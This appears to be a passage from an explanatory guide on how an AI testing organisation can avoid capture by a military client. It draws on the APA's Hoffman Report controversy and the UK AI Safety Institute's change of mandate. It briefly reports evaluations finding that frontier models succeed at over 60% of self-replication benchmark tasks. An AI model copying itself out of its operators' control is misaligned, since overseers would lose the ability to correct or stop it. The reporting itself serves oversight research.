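The investigators could not compel anyone to testify and had no security clearances, and a few important witnesses refused to meet them. Military psychologists raised more serious objections, collected in the Society for Military Psychology's *The Hoffman Report*. Four people named in the investigators' report, including the Army psychologist Morgan Banks, called its key conclusion false and said the report left out "very restrictive" Defense Department guidelines that governed interrogations at the time. The society, a division of the APA, also questioned the report's accuracy and completeness. Another psychologist, Richard Kilburg, argued that the investigators had guessed at people's motives and misrepresented interviews.

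The objection about the military's guidelines is important because the APA would not have been lax if it had copied strict rules. Hoffman and colleagues describe the military's guidance as vague and say it did not prohibit stress positions or sleep deprivation. In 2016 the APA hired Hoffman again to consider the objections, and former chairs of its ethics committee complained that this was a conflict of interest.

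Three retired military psychologists also sued Hoffman, his firm and the APA for defamation. A trial court dismissed the case under a local law against suits meant to silence public debate, and the full District of Columbia Court of Appeals upheld that law in *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025). But on 15 May 2026 a panel of the same court reversed the dismissal. According to a brief supporting the defendants by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), the panel considered whether a reasonable juror could read a March 2005 military guidance document as contradicting the report. Neither appeals ruling settles whether the report is accurate, and the defendants have asked the full court to rehear the case.

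The strictness of the military's rules matters a lot to the reputations of the people involved, but less to an AI evaluator looking for a lesson. If six of a panel's nine voting members work for the client, and the client sees public statements first, outsiders can't tell whether the panel would have reached the same answer freely.

### What the association changed

On 7 August 2015 the American Psychological Association's council voted 157 to 1 to keep psychologists out of national security interrogations. The *Resolution to Amend the 2006 and 2013 Council Resolutions* (2015) bars them from conducting, supervising, attending or assisting such interrogations. They may still advise on general policy for humane questioning and work on ordinary police interrogations in which the suspect has full constitutional rights. At Guantanamo they may only work for the detainees, work for an independent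 human rights body or provide care to military staff.

The resolution also changed how the APA defines cruel treatment. The APA had used the US government's narrow reading of the UN Convention Against Torture. It now follows the convention itself and, where legal standards conflict, holds members to the highest one. The council reasoned that professional ethics should not depend on an order or a law, because a president or Congress can withdraw it. If an AI evaluator defines a "safe" agent as one that meets the ministry's current standard, that definition has the same weakness, because the ministry can lower the standard on its own.

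The APA also updated its ethics code so that nobody can use it to justify violating human rights, and planned to re-examine the place of its ethics office, according to Psychiatric News. In October 2015 the APA asked federal officials to withdraw psychologists from the work it had banned. The Defense Department replied in January 2016, asking the association to consider several points. In August 2017 the APA was still asking the White House to let military psychologists follow its policy (American Psychological Association, 2017).

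### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

An organisation can also change direction openly. On 14 February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, but would continue to study how people could use AI for cyber-attacks or to make chemical and biological weapons. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.

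Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But eWeek reported that its stated goal at its launch in November 2023 was to "explore all the risks". Both accounts could be roughly true if the institute had done little work on bias, but people who expected it to do more had still lost that prospect.

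In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. Other programmes in the same department would deal with bias. Kyle also told the institute to test models wherever they came from, and wrote that Britain could not ignore risks that come from the models themselves and not from people misusing them.

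Critics saw a turn towards defence at the UK AI Safety Institute. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed the prospect of the institute examining the dangers of military AI, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, objected that the institute's mandate had shifted twice in 15 months. A minister can change the mandate again because it was created by a minister without legislation.

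The institute's publications since then do not suggest that it has given up on the risks that alignment researchers study. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models succeeded at more than 60% of benchmark tasks related to self-replication, though they are unlikely to copy themselves in the real world under current conditions. Self-replication is a loss-of-control risk, which a body interested only in crime and foreign attackers would have little reason to study. Rost also considers the institute more open than any of the AI companies' voluntary schemes, citing its published evaluations and its free testing software, Inspect.

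The criticism is therefore strongest on bias. Losing the work on bias matters for military uses too, because an agent that misreads one dialect or ethnic group more often than others could lead a force to attack the wrong people. The minister made the change publicly and gave reasons, so it was not strictly mandate drift. But a partner that joined the institute to study bias would have had as much reason to reconsider the partnership as if the change had been gradual.

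### Warning signs that can be counted

People inside an organisation get used to small changes, so the evaluator should choose some numbers to track before the contract starts and have someone outside the project report them to the board every six months. The six-month interval is a made-up example.

| What to count | At the start | Investigate if | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned tests whose results are public | 18 of 20 | Fewer than 15 of 20 | One unusually sensitive system |
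| Staff with security clearances | 1 of 30 | More than 3 of 30 | A short project that needs them |
| Income from work on military systems, whoever pays | 6% | More than 11% | Another funder has left |
| Serious faults found in ten tests of the ministry's agents | 4 | 1 or none | The agents have improved |
| Ministry requests the evaluator turned down in a year | 3 | None | The ministry has learned what to ask for |
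| Outside advisers on the project who have worked for the ministry | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Few other people have the expertise |

The third row counts the institute's money because the evaluator would earn it by testing a military system. If the board counted only payments from the ministry, the share would be zero no matter how much military work the evaluator did.

The number of serious faults is the most revealing figure and the hardest to interpret. If four tests in ten normally reveal a serious fault, ten tests will reveal one or none about 5% of the time by chance. That is unusual enough to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the testers have become more lenient. The evaluator can check by giving old and new transcripts, without dates or clients' names, to a colleague who has never dealt with the ministry. If the colleague finds serious faults that the project team called minor, the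 testers have become more lenient. If not, the agents have probably improved.

Tracking changes in an evaluator's vocabulary requires reading its reports as well as counting terms. An outsider can take one report from each year and mark every term that came from the ministry. *A Human Rights and Ethics Crisis Facing the World's Largest Organization (2018)*, an article about the APA, lists euphemism among the things that weaken a profession's ethics. It also warns against confusing professional ethics with "guild ethics", which puts the profession's own interests first. An evaluator makes a similar mistake if it judges a contract by how much the contract helps the AI testing industry.

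### Exit conditions for the invented evaluator

The evaluator should investigate when it sees a warning sign and end the cooperation when an exit condition is met. It should write its exit conditions before signing, when nobody's job depends on the cooperation yet, and include them in its agreement with the civilian institute.

| Event and threshold | Who must act | What happens to data | What happens to staff |
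|---|---|---|---|
| A report is still unpublished 60 days after the ministry's review began | The research director stops work within 7 days | The evaluator publishes its method and the list of planned tests | The two test designers move to civilian projects |
| The inspector general confirms one forbidden use of unpublished results | The board's chair stops work the same day | The evaluator retires its secret questions and announces that its result no longer applies | Staff end all contact with the ministry except safety warnings |
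| The ministry's country enters a war, or the ministry gives the agent to a force at war | The chair pauses work within 24 hours, and it ends after 14 days unless four-fifths of the board vote to resume | The evaluator locks the test files during the pause | Anyone may leave the project at once |
| Military work provides more than 11% of income for two quarters in a row | The finance director gives notice on the newest contract within 30 days | The evaluator gives its finished work to the institute | The evaluator hires no permanent staff with this money |
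| Two of the five partners leave and cite the contract | The executive director gives notice within 30 days | The evaluator returns or deletes the partners' data if they ask | Staff who worked with those partners help close the joint projects |
| Officials gain the power to change the institute's findings | The outside reviewer confirms it, and the executive director gives notice within 7 days | The evaluator asks for its secret questions back | Any staff working at the institute return |

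The project's manager makes none of these decisions, because a manager who chose to stop would have to admit that the project had failed. Under the table's default rule for a war, the work stops unless the board votes to resume it, so members who want to continue have to persuade the others. Without that rule, the work would probably continue while a divided board argued.

The evaluator also has to protect the conditions themselves. The APA's board used an emergency to bypass its council, and Hoffman and colleagues found emails recording the votes of only 11 of the board's 12 members. The evaluator's board should be able to tighten a condition immediately but should have to announce any loosening 30 days in advance, so that an official who needs an answer within days can't get the threshold changed first.

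The evaluator must also be able to afford to leave. The two designers cost $600,000 a year, so paying them for six months while they find other work would cost $300,000, a tenth of the evaluator's reserves. Under the ministry's original offer, six months' pay for five people would have cost $750,000. The smaller contract is therefore easier for the board to end.

### When a threat to leave has force

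The evaluator may be able to fix a problem by warning that it will leave. A ministry that weighs costs and benefits will give in if

b × (1 − q) × W > k

where W is what the test is worth to the ministry, q is again the chance of an equally good replacement, b is the chance, in the ministry's view, that the evaluator really will leave, and k is what the concession would cost the ministry. Suppose W is 100, q is 0.5 and k is 20. If the ministry is 80% sure that the evaluator will leave, the left side is 40 and the threat works. If the ministry is only 30% sure, the left side is 15 and it fails. It also fails if the ministry is 80% sure but q is 0.9, because the left side is then only 8.

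An evaluator's threat to leave is more believable if it has published its exit conditions and has healthy reserves, and less believable if it has repeatedly made the threat without carrying it out. The evaluator can't do much about q. A supplier that is easy to replace may lose other business as well as the contract, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms. An evaluator in that position should leave if it has to, but it shouldn't expect the ministry to change its mind.

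An evaluator's bargaining position depends on timing as much as scarcity, and it is strongest just before the ministry can cite the result. In late June 2005 the Defense Department badly wanted the APA's report. The Army's surgeon general was about to face questions in the Senate, and an assistant to the secretary of defense was reportedly waiting by the fax machine for the report. The APA could have asked for a list of forbidden techniques in return for its approval. Once it had published the report, it had much less to withhold, and it did not ban taking part in interrogations outright until ten years later.

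The first warning should be private and specific, such as "we will stop on 1 March unless the report is public by then". An official may be able to meet a private deadline but not a public one, because giving in publicly would look like a defeat. If the ministry misses the deadline, the evaluator should leave and publicly explain why. Partners who hear only that the project has ended can't tell whether the evaluator stood by its rules or the ministry lost interest.

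### The cost of leaving work unfinished

Leaving can also harm people. When Médecins Sans Frontières left Afghanistan, its patients had to rely on whoever took over its clinics. Some military psychologists make a similar argument against the APA's ban. The Society for Military Psychology objects that the ban stops psychologists from supporting interrogations meant to prevent attacks, and Banks says he was doing the opposite of enabling torture. If some psychologists did restrain interrogators, the ban removed that restraint. An evaluator who stops working on a dangerous agent could likewise remove a restraint on it.

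The earlier calculation also works for a half-finished project. The work through the institute was worth 8, so suppose the remaining half is worth 4. Time and money already spent don't count, because leaving won't bring them back. If there is a 50% chance that someone else would finish the job equally well, staying adds only 2. With an important partner worth 40, the evaluator should leave if the chance of losing that partner by staying is above 5%. But a successor may be hard to find mid-project. If the chance of an equally good successor is only 20%, staying adds 3.2, and the evaluator should accept a risk of up to 8%.

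Good records make it easier to leave. If another tester can continue from the evaluator's files, the chance of a successor may return to 50%, and fewer people lose protection. For much the same reason, the Oslo Guidelines require soldiers to hand over vital services before they leave. The evaluator should write a handover file every three months, listing its tests, its findings and the work that remains. It should also divide the project into stages that each produce a usable result, so that if it leaves after the third of four stages, only the last is lost.

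The hardest case is when an exit condition takes effect before the ministry has fixed a dangerous fault. The evaluator should report the fault at once to the ministry and to the inspector or legislative committee named in the agreement. It can then offer to help repair only that fault for up to 30 days, without charging a fee or starting new tests. If the country has gone to war, repairing the agent may also help the country fight, so the board should limit even this help to faults that endanger civilians or the agent's own users. The evaluator should leave after 30 days even if the repair is unfinished, because the ministry could otherwise keep it there indefinitely by leaving one fault unfixed.
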